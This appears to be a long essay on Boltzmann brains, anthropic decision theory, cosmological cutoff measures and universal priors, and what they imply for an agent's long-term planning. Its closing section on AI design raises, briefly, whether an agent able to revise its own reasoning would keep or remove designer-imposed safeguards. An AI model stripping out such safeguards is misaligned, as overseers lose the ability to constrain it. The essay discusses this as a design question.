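U(a) and H(a) stand for your goals and your happiness, as in the causal formula. The sum covers every Boltzmann brain b that does a if and only if you do. P(b) is the probability that the brain exists, not the probability that you are that brain. U(a_b) is what the brain's act does for your goals, and H_b(a_b) is the brain's own happiness. Armstrong again leaves out what short-lived brains do to the world, which gives

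U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b)H_b(a_b)

Being confident that you are ordinary makes the happiness of Boltzmann brains unimportant in the causal formula, but makes no difference in the functional formula. In the earlier choice between resting for one unit of happiness and working for a million units of good, the functional formula favours rest if you expect more than about a million brains to decide as you do and get the same happiness from resting.

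Armstrong warns against counting brains that your decision doesn't affect. Suppose you learn that the universe contains many momentary Boltzmann brains like you, some happy and some sad. Cheering up wouldn't make more of them happy, because chance has already determined how many there are of each kind. It would only change which of them are your copies.

Armstrong compares this to a blackmail letter from someone who can predict what you will do. The blackmailer truthfully writes that you have termites if and only if you won't send 1,000 pounds. If you are the kind of person who pays, the letter arrives only when your house is free of termites, so paying doesn't get rid of them.

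*Momentism ethics for Boltzmann brains* makes the same mistake in its claim about creating infinite happiness. The Boltzmann brains disintegrate before a decision could affect how they feel.

Armstrong thinks a Boltzmann brain counts only if it lasts at least a second or so and its next experience depends on what it decides. On this view, becoming calmer or more altruistic in general does nothing for such brains. Your choice matters to them only when you are thinking about Boltzmann brains and decide to be happy for their sake.

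One reader objected that you should think happy thoughts all the time. The reader argued that simple decision procedures are more common among Boltzmann brains than complicated ones, and yours is probably fairly simple, so the largest group of brains will do whatever you do. This argument requires brains that really carry out the procedure, and another reader doubted that many do, since a Boltzmann brain is as likely to have false thoughts as true ones.

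Armstrong's warning is correct for momentary brains, but an agent that values total happiness is still short-sighted. A person in a room formed by a fluctuation can think normally, decide to eat some chocolate, and enjoy it for an hour. Universe B has time for enormous numbers of these people, so the agent still chooses the chocolate even if it ignores every shorter-lived fluctuation.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

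In *Forcing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky challenges anyone who hopes to do without self-locating probability. A coin flip determines whether a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room, or the reverse. You wake in a red room. How likely is it that most of the rooms are green? Yudkowsky thinks only two answers might be coherent. One is about one in a billion, because if most rooms were green, most copies would have seen green. The other is 50 per cent, because somebody would wake in a red room either way.

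Anyone who answers 50 per cent is ignoring how rare their experience is among all the copies. Yudkowsky asks why such a person doesn't believe that they are a Boltzmann brain. A process that randomly generates every possible experience is bound to generate theirs, and it seems simpler than the laws of physics. Nearly all the experiences it generates are noise, but someone who ignores rarity can't count this as evidence against it. They should therefore believe that such a process produced them and expect to dissolve in the next instant, no matter how many times that prediction fails.

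Yudkowsky rejected this conclusion but couldn't say what was wrong with the argument. He also thought the bet with 18 and 2 rooms showed that the right answer was 50 per cent.

One reader replied that if the number of copies is irrelevant to what you believe, the huge number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant too. The reader argued that numbers should instead affect what you value, since a mistake by a billion people can be worse than a mistake by one. Yudkowsky answered that the random process would still be favored because it is simpler. Whether it is simpler depends on how you measure simplicity, since the hypothesis also has to specify which of the experiences is yours.

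Another reader turned the question into a game. Each copy states a probability X that most rooms are the colour of its own, and scores ln(X) if this is true and ln(1 − X) if it is false. It is true for a billion copies and false for one. If you give the billion as a group the same weight as the single copy, answering 50 per cent scores about −0.69 on average and near-certainty scores about −10. If you weight every copy equally, 50 per cent still scores about −0.69, but near-certainty scores about −0.00000002, which is better.

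The best answer to the game therefore depends on your values, as a policy theorist would expect. But a good policy for answering questions isn't always a good guide to the truth. The same reader noted that if you hated your future self, you would want that person to state a probability of zero that the sky is blue, which clearly isn't what they should believe.

Other replies come close to Armstrong's advice to choose as if you will survive. One reader added that long plans make sense only if people who survive the first three seconds have a good chance of living for years, a condition that Carroll's rule meets.

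None of this explains why our experience is orderly. In the discussion under *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains*, a commenter who cared more about copies in simple locations faced the objection that preferences don't explain what we see, since someone who cared only about worlds in which they won the lottery still shouldn't expect to win. The commenter replied that explanations matter only if they improve decisions, and that a person who had planned only for winning would have no reason to investigate why they had won. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a cosmologist who wants to know whether universe B is real.

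A critic in the discussion of Dai's *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* complained that the updateless theory "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". The table for chocolate and weights supports this complaint, since the theory doesn't determine a choice until someone specifies whether to value the world, the average or the total. But making those values explicit is useful, because two people with the same beliefs can then see why they choose differently.

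An agent may be able to choose good policies and still keep self-locating credences. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the rules for these credences have their own justification, so they shouldn't be abandoned just because they give bad results when combined with a particular decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores whether an agent that considers only the effects of its own act could arrive at the best policy by changing its self-locating beliefs.

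*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* suggests a compromise for an agent that can play a suitable game repeatedly and remember the results. The agent starts by valuing its copies according to an average of the self-sampling and self-indication rules. Each copy then acts on whichever rule better fits its memories, as if it had learned the rule was true. This wouldn't help with Boltzmann brains, whose memories of earlier games are accidents.

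### When there are infinitely many copies

Self-sampling and self-indication both break down if there are infinitely many observers. Armstrong argues that anthropic decision theory still works if the agent has bounded utilities or a finite number of options.

A finite number of options isn't enough for an agent that values total happiness. If infinitely many fluctuations enjoy the chocolate and infinitely many ordinary copies benefit from the weights, both totals are infinite and neither is larger. Bounded utilities give finite scores, but the scores may be equal. Suppose a total happiness of T is worth T/(T + 100), which never exceeds 1. Both policies then approach a score of 1 as the number of copies grows, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

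An agent with goals about the wider world can sometimes avoid this problem. The long project does more good than the quick one wherever an ordinary copy acts, and neither does any good where a bare Boltzmann brain acts. The long project is therefore better in some places and worse in none, so the agent can choose it without counting its copies. This reasoning fails if people in fluctuated rooms can help their companions, because the quick project is then better in those rooms.

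One reader of *Forcing Anthropics* argued that infinity justifies extreme patience. If everything possible happens somewhere, some other brain continues every brief life. You are then in effect immortal, so it would be worth suffering for a hundred years to be happier for the rest of eternity. Armstrong's warning applies here too, because those later brains form by chance whatever you do now. Your suffering would only change which of them continue your life.

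An agent that chooses a policy can avoid asking which copy it is. But whenever the early reward benefits some copies and the late one benefits others, it still has to know how many fluctuations there are for each ordinary observer. With infinitely many of both, that ratio depends on the cosmological measure. Under the scale-factor cutoff, an agent that values total happiness should lift the weights, provided every kind of space decays faster than it produces fluctuations that can enjoy the chocolate. If it counts pocket by pocket and space like ours lasts long enough, it should eat the chocolate.

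## Can a measure shorten an agent's expected future without Boltzmann brains?

A measure can affect an agent's plans even if no Boltzmann brain ever forms. Wherever a cutoff falls, some people's later years lie beyond it. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) concluded that these people's futures really end at the cutoff, and that ours will probably end within about 5 billion years.

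### Lives that cross the boundary

Imagine people who live for just over an hour. They look at their watches at 1 o'clock and 2 o'clock, and nothing can kill them in between. For some of them, the cutoff falls between the two times, so the number of 1 o'clock sightings, N1, is larger than the number of 2 o'clock sightings, N2. If probabilities are ratios of these counts, someone who sees 1 o'clock has an N2/N1 chance of seeing 2 o'clock. Bousso and colleagues interpret the remaining probability, 1 − N2/N1, as the chance that time ends for that person within the hour.

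Moving the cutoff later doesn't help, because an eternally inflating universe grows exponentially. In the toy model with g = 2, about half of the regions counted are new wherever the cutoff falls, so only about half reach their next step before it. Freivogel compares this to a population that grows exponentially until doomsday, in which a fixed share of everyone who has ever lived is alive on the last day, however late it comes.

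How soon time should end depends on the cutoff. With the scale-factor cutoff, the chance of lasting until some later date is one divided by the factor by which space will have grown in volume by then. The volume of our universe will double in about 3.3 billion years, so there is a 50 per cent chance that time ends before that. The average time left is 5 billion years. (These figures use the average expansion of the universe and ignore the complications inside galaxies.)

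The causal patch, a close relative of the causal diamond, counts everything that could send a signal to the end of a single path through spacetime. Expansion carries galaxies out of this region, and time ends for them as they leave. Under this measure, the average time left is 5.3 billion years, with a 50 per cent chance that time ends within 3.7 billion years.

Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second. This is another form of the youngness problem, and we can rule out that cutoff because we are still here.

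### Are the interrupted lives real?

One objection is that the interruption is an artefact of counting. If you listed every clock made on Earth up to today, some would have struck 1 but not yet 2, and you wouldn't conclude that those clocks will never strike 2.

Bousso and colleagues answer with two imaginary civilizations that both grow exponentially. In one, births eventually stop and everyone lives out their full hour. In the other, a comet kills everyone at once. A count that stops before the final day looks the same in both, and only the complete history shows whether any lives actually ended early. A civilization on Earth has a finite history that can be checked in full, but in eternal inflation the complete history is infinite and gives no ratios. Bousso and colleagues therefore argue that the cutoff defines the set of events rather than sampling from a larger one.

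Another way out would be to bend the boundary so that it never passes through anyone's life. But then the rule would have to depend on where matter is, not just on the shape of spacetime, and they doubt that anyone could state such a rule precisely. They accept that a reader who is certain that time can't end should reject one of their assumptions, which are that inflation is eternal, that probabilities are relative frequencies, and that a geometric cutoff defines those frequencies.

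Under the causal patch, nobody would see the end coming, because anyone in a position to watch another object vanish would reach the boundary first. Bousso and colleagues also suggest a possible physical explanation for the end. To someone outside a black hole, an object that falls in seems to heat up and merge with the horizon, and the same might happen to us at the edge of the patch. The scale-factor cutoff has no comparable explanation.

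### The sleepers

Guth and Vanchurin devised a puzzle that seems to support the end of time. An experimenter flips a fair coin to decide which of two volunteers will sleep for a minute and which for an hour, without telling them the result. The same experiment happens all over the multiverse. For example, one experiment might start at hour 0, four at hour 1, 16 at hour 2 and 64 at hour 3.

A count that stops a few minutes after hour 3 includes 85 people waking from short naps but only 21 from long ones. The ratio approaches 4 to 1 as the count continues. A volunteer who wakes without a clock should therefore be 80 per cent sure that their nap was short, even though the coin was fair and nobody has learned anything about how it landed.

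If time really ends at the cutoff, the shift makes sense. Of the 85 long sleepers, 64 never wake up, so waking is evidence of a short nap. If the chance of waking from a long nap is one in four, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8 that the nap was short. Olum compares this to waking up after heart surgery. Before the operation, you are told that your problem is equally likely to be minor or severe, and that few patients survive if it is severe. If you wake up, you should be fairly confident that it was minor.

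But if time doesn't end, every sleeper wakes and learns nothing by waking, so the odds have changed for no apparent reason. The cutoff also makes the odds even again if the volunteers go back to sleep without learning anything and both wake just over an hour after the coin flip.

In our universe the effect would be far too small to notice. Under the scale-factor cutoff, an extra hour of sleep would change the odds by about two parts in 10^14.

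### Guth and Vanchurin's reply

In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin argue that the cutoff is only a step in calculating a limit. However large N is, half of the whole numbers up to N have doubles greater than N, but every whole number can still be doubled. A multiverse, like the whole numbers, can be defined by a starting point and a rule for getting to the next step, so the people beyond the cutoff are part of the model before anyone chooses a measure.

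This is a strong answer to the claim that the cutoff defines which events exist, but it doesn't yet explain why the sleepers' odds change. Guth and Vanchurin attribute the change to what they call time-delay bias. Suppose the experimenter uses no volunteers and just publishes one report after a minute and another after an hour. Each experiment produces both reports, but in the example above, four times as many one-minute reports as one-hour reports appear at any given time, because the one-hour reports come from an earlier and smaller batch of experiments. A volunteer who accepts the cutoff can predict from the start that the odds will be 4 to 1 when they wake.

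They check this with bets. If the volunteers settle their bets on waking, the break-even odds are 4 to 1, but if everyone settles just after the hour, the odds are even. The two results agree if money earns interest at the rate at which the multiverse expands. Under the scale-factor cutoff, that rate is now about 2 × 10^−10 a year in our universe, so a billion dollars would earn about 20 cents a year.

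An agent can choose how much to care about its own future and doesn't have to discount it at this rate. Guth and Vanchurin say that the measure has no effect on your chance of being alive at 90. It implies that the multiverse contains more young copies of you than old ones, but this matters only if you are unsure how old you are.

They also consider whether someone could use naps to get good news. Suppose you would like the Higgs boson to have one of two possible masses. You ask a friend to wake you a minute after the measurement if it has that mass, and an hour after if it doesn't. When you wake, the cutoff implies that the boson probably has the mass you wanted. But you have only slept through the first hour of the worlds you didn't want. From the second hour on, the odds are even again, so an agent that cares about the rest of its life gains nothing.

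Guth and Vanchurin claim only that such measures are consistent, not that any is correct. They concede that their opponents' view may have an advantage, because if time ends, the universe is finite and counting gives definite probabilities, whereas their own version offers no physical reason to use one cutoff instead of another.

### Olum's diagnosis and later answers

Olum agrees with Bousso and colleagues that a cutoff gives coherent probabilities if time really ends there, but sees no reason to think it does. A universe that ends is finite, so its probabilities can be calculated without a cutoff. Not knowing how to calculate probabilities in an infinite universe doesn't show that ours is finite. And if it is finite, the reason could just as well be that inflation isn't eternal.

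A real end of time would also solve Olum's problem of the tiger and the two doors. The agent should run to the door that will probably be unlocked in the worlds that continue, because the choice makes no difference in the worlds that end. Armstrong's advice to choose as if you will survive follows the same reasoning.

Within a year of publishing this conclusion, Freivogel wrote that predicting an end of time with no obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong". But he also wrote that avoiding that prediction would seem to require a radical change in how physicists think about measures.

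Noorbala and Vanchurin (2010), in *Geocentric cosmology*, had already proposed such a change. They would use a measure only once, to assign probabilities to an experiment's initial state, and use ordinary physics for everything afterwards. A healthy sleeper would then be as likely to wake from a long nap as a doctor would expect. Bousso and colleagues thought it unlikely that such a measure could be both well defined and consistent with observation.

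In *Watchers of the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) tried counting the events along a single path that passes safely through collapsing regions into new ones and so never ends. The sleeper problem remains because expansion carries people away from the path, so someone who sleeps longer is less likely to be near it on waking. Counting each experiment from its beginning would avoid this but bring back the stationary measure's runaway problem. Garriga and Vilenkin knew of no measure that avoided the sleeper effect, and they accepted it as a mild bias.

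*Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) still presents the puzzle as an argument against every geometric cutoff. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) replaces counting up to a late boundary with two priors, one for when our pocket universe formed and one for the vacuum it came from. *Directed Percolation Criticality in Eternal Inflation* (2023) argues that our data overwhelmingly favour treating all formation times as equally likely over weighting late times by volume. These probabilities concern which kind of pocket universe we live in, so they give no reason to expect anyone's life to stop at a boundary.

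The case for an end of time is weak because it relies on inferring a physical event from a calculation method that physicists adopted for other reasons. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (Linde and Noorbala, 2010) adds to the doubt with its finding that the scale-factor cutoff's predictions jump when a small change to a model stops its inflation from being eternal. If the end of time were real, our life expectancy could change just as abruptly depending on whether inflation ever stops in places we can never reach.

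### Survival over a year, a century and a billion years

The table gives the survival weight that each position implies, leaving out ordinary causes of death. The first two rows follow from Bousso and colleagues' formulas. The last row shows Carroll's rule for comparison.

| Position | One year | One century | One billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time ends at the edge of the causal patch | 1 − 2 × 10^−10 | 1 − 2 × 10^−8 | About 0.83 |
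| Time ends at the scale-factor cutoff | 1 − 2 × 10^−10 | 1 − 2 × 10^−8 | About 0.81 |
| Time ends at the proper-time cutoff (ruled out) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Guth and Vanchurin: time goes on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Olum: no coherent measure, and no reason to expect an end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carroll's rule, with a credence of 0.225 in universe B | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The risk of 2 × 10^−8 per century is close to Carroll's figure for a vacuum that decays just fast enough for the decay to finish. The expansion rate of space determines both risks.

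A bare Boltzmann brain's future is far shorter. If the brain lasted a second, 5.3 billion years would be more than 10^17 times as long.

The risk from a cutoff is also nearly constant, whereas a fluctuation's survival weight drops almost at once. An agent that faces a constant risk makes the same trade-off between this year and next whenever it chooses, so it has no reason to keep putting off its work, even if it distrusts its memories of surviving. It has no special reason to distrust them, because people who reach a cutoff have had real pasts. Believing in the end of time therefore doesn't undermine the evidence for it the way believing in universe B does.

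### Which plans would change?

With a survival weight of 1 − 2 × 10^−10, a reward that arrives a year later has to be larger by only two parts in ten billion to be worth the wait. That difference is too small to affect plans to save for a pension, raise children, cure diseases or protect a planet for the next million years.

The difference matters for goals that extend over many billions of years. Suppose an agent wants a civilization to flourish for a trillion years and values each year equally. If the agent is certain that time ends at the edge of the causal patch, it should expect only 5.3 billion of those years, or about half a per cent. A plan to store energy now and use it in a trillion years would have a survival weight of about 10^−80, so the agent should use the energy much sooner.

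Caring about others instead of itself wouldn't restore the agent's patience. An agent that is indifferent to its own happiness can ignore the possibility that it is a bare Boltzmann brain. But a cutoff also ends time for the people it wants to help, so later benefits to them are less likely to happen.

Even so, only an agent almost certain that time will end would have reason to give up its longest plans. An agent that gave the end of time a credence of one in ten would have a survival weight of at least 0.9 at any horizon, and would still expect about 900 billion of the trillion years.

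## Would a prior that favours simple hypotheses prevent the collapse?

An agent that considers itself equally likely to be any observer with its memories can end up planning only for the next moment, because so many of those observers are fluctuations. The universal prior instead gives more credence to observers with shorter descriptions. Most of the exp(10^122) fluctuations in universe B need an extremely long description to single them out, so each gets almost no credence.

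### Weighing hypotheses in bits

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964. In it, each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a sequence of observations, coded as 0s and 1s. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. To predict what comes next, an agent discards every program whose output conflicts with its observations so far, then, for each possible continuation, adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output it.

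Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the example of a string that looks random but consists of the binary digits of π. Describing the digits as coin flips takes one bit per digit, whereas a program that calculates π has a fixed length. After enough digits, the π program is the better hypothesis.

Hutter's main point is that a hypothesis must describe both the world and your place in it. A very short program can write out all the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string. Every finite pattern appears somewhere in that string, including a complete record of our universe. But you can't predict anything from the string until you know where in it you are, and stating that position takes as many bits as writing out the record. Hutter finds the same fault in a universe of random bits, which he compares to Boltzmann's idea.

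The relevant length is therefore that of the program for the world plus that of the program that picks out your observations. The second program can be short for an ordinary observer. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3 × 10^22 stars, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among 7 billion takes another 33. Placing the Earth in one of eight orbits, instead of at the centre of the solar system, therefore added only 3 bits to the second program and made astronomers' theory much simpler.

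### What a Boltzmann brain costs

The address that picks out one of N fluctuations takes about log2 N bits, so each fluctuation gets a weight of 1/N. The N weights add up to 1, however large N is. In universe B, where each address is about 1.4 × 10^122 bits long, all the fluctuations together therefore have no more weight than a single one that needed no address.

That total is then spread over every experience a random brain could have. Page and Elga relied on the same spread in ordinary Bayesian updating. Neal's estimate of one bit per neuron gives a brain about 10^11 bits of memory. If all sets of memories are equally likely, brains with exactly your memories get only 2^(−10^11) of the total.

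An ordinary life is also full of accidents, and a theory's total bit count must include the information needed to specify them. For theories that involve chance, Hutter adds log2(1/P) bits, where P is the probability that the theory gives to the observations. Suppose, very cautiously, that the laws of nature and an ordinary history account for only 1 per cent of the content of your memories. Hutter roughly estimates that a program simulating known physics would take ten pages of code, or about 160,000 bits.

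| What has to be described | Ordinary observer | All Boltzmann brains together |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | 160,000 bits | 160,000 bits |
| Which observer | 111 bits | 0 bits, because the number cancels |
| Your memories | 9.9 × 10^10 bits | 10^11 bits |

The ordinary observer's total is about a billion bits shorter, so the odds against being a Boltzmann brain are about 2^(10^9) to 1. Both columns leave out the instructions for recognizing a person or a brain, which are tiny by comparison. The indifference principle, which this approach rejects, gives the opposite answer because it counts the brains with your memories, and there are still about exp(10^122) of them.

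Larger fluctuations are harder to dismiss, because events inside them can be orderly. A program could list all the gas clouds that form by chance and collapse into a star with planets, then pick out a person who evolves there. The number of clouds cancels as before. But no other stars would be visible from those planets, so any memories of them would be accidents, and each bit of order in those memories would halve the hypothesis's weight.

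A fluctuation as large as everything you have evidence about would explain your memories as well as the Big Bang does. The prior penalises this hypothesis only for its extra instructions, which isn't enough to give overwhelming odds against it. But a fluctuation that large would last for billions of years, so being in one would hardly affect your plans.

The prior also barely affects the choice between universes A and B. If the program lists stars in order of birth, the Sun's address is equally long in both universes, since the endless empty time in B comes after the last star. In an eternally inflating universe, the weights of all the addresses add up to at most 1 even if there are infinitely many of them. An agent using the prior therefore doesn't need a cutoff, because these weights, which are set by the lengths of the addresses, serve as a measure.

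### Induction without a location

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) applies the same mathematics to the view that an observer has no location in any world. The theory's central principle is that the probability of your next state is the one a universal method of induction would assign it, given your present state. Müller concludes that betting on being a Boltzmann brain is always a mistake, even if such brains are extremely common.

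Müller's earlier paper *Law without law* (2017) gives the detailed version. It represents your state as a string of bits, x, that grows one bit at a time. The probability that the next bit is b is the universal prior's weight for x followed by b, divided by its weight for x, adjusted so that the probabilities for 0 and 1 add to 1.

A theorem in *Mind before matter* (2018) explains why orderly experiences should continue under this rule. It applies to any yes-or-no test of your state, such as whether your surroundings still obey the usual laws. If the answer has been yes for enough states in a row, it will very probably be yes for the next one. The theorem doesn't depend on how many copies of you exist, so it holds in any cosmology.

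Hutter assumes a real world and asks where in it you are, whereas Müller assumes only the states and derives the appearance of a world from them. If the shortest program for a world is K bits long, the probability that your experiences will come to match what that world would produce is at least 2^−K. Müller's model assumes that each state contains all the earlier ones, so nobody ever forgets anything. This is a weakness, and Müller is working on a version without the assumption.

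### Is the problem specific to cosmology?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that Boltzmann brains are one case of a general problem about learning. Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and you learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. If you started by treating all functions as equally likely, these examples give you no reason to guess that it turns 0 into 0, as most people would. There are 19^16 functions that fit the examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Learning the outputs for all the other numbers wouldn't help either.

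The same thing happens if you treat every possible state of the universe as equally likely. Nearly all states are in equilibrium, so you should expect any order you have seen to dissolve at once, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help. Ebtekar and colleagues allow the observer a gigabyte of memory in a known state, most of it blank. The observer can then record some measurements, but the entropy of its beliefs about the universe never falls more than a gigabyte below the maximum. That is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin, far too small a reduction for the observer to infer that a planet exists.

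Observers with a universal prior will regard themselves as ordinary and reason normally, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to judge a cosmological theory by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts. This contradicts Carroll, who would reject theories that predict a universe full of them.

Their argument shows that nobody can learn from experience without favouring some hypotheses in advance, but not that this preference has to extend to places within a world. Carroll could use a universal prior to choose between laws of physics and still divide credence equally among everyone with the same data, which would bring the problem back. So their conclusion about cosmology depends on whether places with short descriptions deserve more credence than places with long ones.

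### Does the description language matter?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. But a program that translates from one language to another has a fixed length. If the program is 10,000 bits long, switching languages can change the odds by a factor of at most about 2^10,000, which is negligible next to 2^(10^9). Only a language with about a billion bits of suitable material already built in could make it likely that you are a Boltzmann brain. The choice of language matters much more for galaxy-sized fluctuations, where the margin is smaller.

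Ebtekar and colleagues would replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information an agent already has. *Hamlet* is a long text, but someone who has a copy needs only the title to retrieve it. They prove that a rival method can predict substantially better than theirs only if its code contains extra information about the data.

This creates a difficulty with Boltzmann brains, because if all your memories count as background information, hypotheses no longer have to explain them. Suppose a program that outputs noise from now on is 50 bits long, while one that extracts the laws of physics from your memories and applies them is 1,000 bits long. The noise program then starts 950 bits ahead and stays ahead until you have received about 950 bits of orderly new data. A second of eyesight would provide that much, but Carroll's worried scientist, who distrusts every memory, could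 never be sure of having received it. The argument works properly only if hypotheses must also explain your memories.

Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior, because there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever produce its next bit. The verdict on Boltzmann brains needs only rough estimates of program length, so this matters more for an agent that has to approximate the prior in everything it does. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work by Grau-Moya and others, who trained a neural network to approximate the prior using data from randomly generated programs. An agent with a poor approximation might fail to find the short program behind its experiences, and would then give too much weight to the hypothesis that they are noise.

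### Does it lead to solipsism?

Tomasik worries that such a prior could favour solipsism, the view that nothing exists except your own experiences. He starts from the idea that you are a random piece of the physical universe. By one of his estimates, the observable universe has enough atoms for about 10^64 pared-down brains, so specifying a random one takes about 213 bits. But there may also be a shorter address that locates you, such as Hutter's 111 bits. A solipsist's program could simulate the whole universe, use the short address to find you, and delete everything else. If the deletion instructions take fewer than 102 bits, solipsism is the simpler hypothesis.

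Hutter's rule avoids this because the ordinary hypothesis can use the short address too. The solipsistic hypothesis then has to specify the deletion as well as the same address. Tomasik agrees that a rule of this kind avoids the most obvious form of the problem.

A simplicity prior could still favour solipsism if describing your brain directly took fewer bits than describing it as part of a universe. That would be true of a mind as simple as the string 11010, but it almost certainly isn't true of a human mind. Tomasik's generous guess for the laws of a universe like ours is 10^10 bits, while the chance he assumes for 10^16 atoms falling into the right places to form even a pared-down brain corresponds to about 3 × 10^16 bits.

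Müller's theory seems more exposed to the charge, since it starts from one observer's states. Müller replies that your friend's brain, in the world that appears to you, also represents a state with its own probabilities. If that state is complex enough compared with the rules that govern it, its probabilities nearly match the probabilities of what you will see happen to your friend. For example, if you will almost certainly see your friend watch the sunrise, then your friend will almost certainly experience it.

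The match can fail in exotic cases. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen asks who is left in front of you if a relative you are talking to makes an improbable jump into a dissolving Boltzmann brain while you still see them chatting as usual. Müller answers that no soul has jumped anywhere, and that every state represented by a conscious person is equally conscious. That makes other people real, but the theory then gives probabilities about your future without a clear account of who "you" are.

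### Why should simple places be more likely?

Simple laws have a long record of successful predictions, but it is less obvious that you are more likely to be at a location with a short description.

Hutter offers a proof that shorter programs deserve more weight. Suppose every program up to 100 bits long is equally likely to describe your situation. Anything written after the end of a program has no effect, so a 10-bit program appears in about 2^90 versions and a 20-bit program in about 2^80. The shorter program is about a thousand times more likely to be yours. The proof is valid, but it assumes that something like a random choice of program put you where you are, which is no easier to justify than a preference for short addresses.

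A better argument is that laws and places are hard to separate. It builds on Hutter's remark that there is no sharp line between a universe and a multiverse. If there is only one universe, the value of the cosmological constant is part of its laws. If all 10^500 vacua of string theory exist, the value depends on which one you are in, and specifying a vacuum takes up to 1,661 bits. Someone who preferred simple laws but was indifferent between places would have to stop counting those bits as soon as they learned that the other vacua were real. Equal credence is also impossible across infinitely many places, so some must get more than others.

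The preference still has strange results. Tomasik notes that it may imply you were more likely to be George Washington than the fourth child of an obscure enslaved family, since a president is easier to single out. One reader replied that "president" is too complicated a concept for a short program to use. But then the prior might favour person number 1,000,000,000 on some list over person number 1,842,017,023, which is just as arbitrary. The prior would also make Ann and her copy disagree about which of them was in the room with the simpler number.

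These cases involve small differences in length between people whose lives are equally orderly, and there is little reason to apply the preference to them. The argument against Boltzmann brains is much stronger. It rests mainly on the billion bits of order in your memories, and your address contributes only 111 bits.

### What should an agent expect next?

An agent using the universal prior expects the future that the shortest explanations of its memories predict. The laws that account for its past also generate an orderly future without making the explanation longer. A future in which everything dissolves needs an extra instruction to specify when the order stops.

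The length of that instruction gives a rough weight for the hypotheses in which order lasts until now and then ends. If each second is one step, someone aged 32 has lived through about a billion steps. Writing a number of that size takes 59 bits in a simple code that Ebtekar and colleagues use for whole numbers. The hypothesis that order ends at this exact second therefore has a relative weight of at most 2^−59, or about one in 6 × 10^17. Adding up the weights for every later second gives about one in a billion. More efficient codes would raise this figure, and round numbers would get extra weight, but the total still shrinks as the orderly record gets longer.

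The agent's survival weight is therefore close to 1 at every horizon, apart from ordinary dangers, compared with 0.775 under Carroll's rule. The agent should lift weights and save for its pension. Unlike Carroll's worried scientist, it has no reason to keep putting things off, because the universal prior ranks hypotheses only by how simply they produce the agent's memories, and the simplest one stays the same from one moment to the next.

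In Müller's version, the probabilities of the next bit always add up to 1, so something always comes next. Müller infers that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it. An agent that believed this might take too few precautions against its own destruction. Hutter's version allows an observer's data to stop, so an agent using it can expect to die from ordinary causes.

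The prior also doesn't determine what an agent should value. Paul Christiano has suggested giving observers moral weight, as well as credence, according to how easy they are to locate. Tomasik finds this repugnant because he thinks the same experience should matter equally wherever it occurs. An agent that shared Tomasik's view and wanted the greatest total happiness for its copies could be almost certain that it was ordinary and still choose the chocolate, for the sake of all the copies in fluctuated rooms that would choose it too.

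## What else could designers do, and what would it cost?

An agent plans only for the next moment because it gives substantial credence to a universe like B, concludes that it is probably a fluctuation, and so treats later rewards as almost worthless. A universal prior would stop the agent from concluding that it is a fluctuation, but designers could also intervene at other points.

| What designers fix | Example | What the agent no longer does |
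|---|---|---|
| Credence in cosmologies | Never give universe B more than 0.01 | Take universe B seriously |
| Self-locating credence | Average over several rules | Conclude that it is almost certainly a fluctuation |
| Goals | Value only results in the outside world | Prefer rewards it will be there to enjoy |
| Decision rule | Choose policies instead of single acts | Put off long-term work at every moment |
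| Hypotheses considered | Ignore those in which no act matters | Let hopeless cases affect its choice |

The discussion accompanying *Superintelligence 25*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, treats an AI's priors and anthropic principles as part of its design. The guide also reports Paul Christiano's view that people don't have to settle decision theory before building human-level AI. The AI might then settle such questions itself, so it matters whether an agent that can revise its own reasoning would keep or remove a safeguard.

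### A ceiling on credence

Designers could cap the agent's credence in universe B at 0.01. Even under the indifference principle, the agent's survival weight would then be at least 0.99, which is high enough for ordinary long-term planning. The cap must apply to the agent's final credence, because an agent that used the self-indication assumption would still become almost certain of B if only its prior were capped.

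A ceiling on one theory also leaves a gap, because an agent that learns of another cosmology full of fluctuations can move its credence there from B. A floor closes this gap. If the agent always gives at least 0.99 of its credence to cosmologies dominated by ordinary observers, it has at most 0.01 left for all the others.

Both limits make the agent worse at cosmology. If physicists found evidence that justified a credence of 0.8 in universe B, a bet that paid 100 dollars if B was real would be worth 80 dollars, but the agent would be willing to sell it for 2 dollars. If the limit also covered worlds full of simulated minds with false memories, the agent would make stranger mistakes. It would think it could use Elga's sensors to bring about any outcome it could test for, not just peace.

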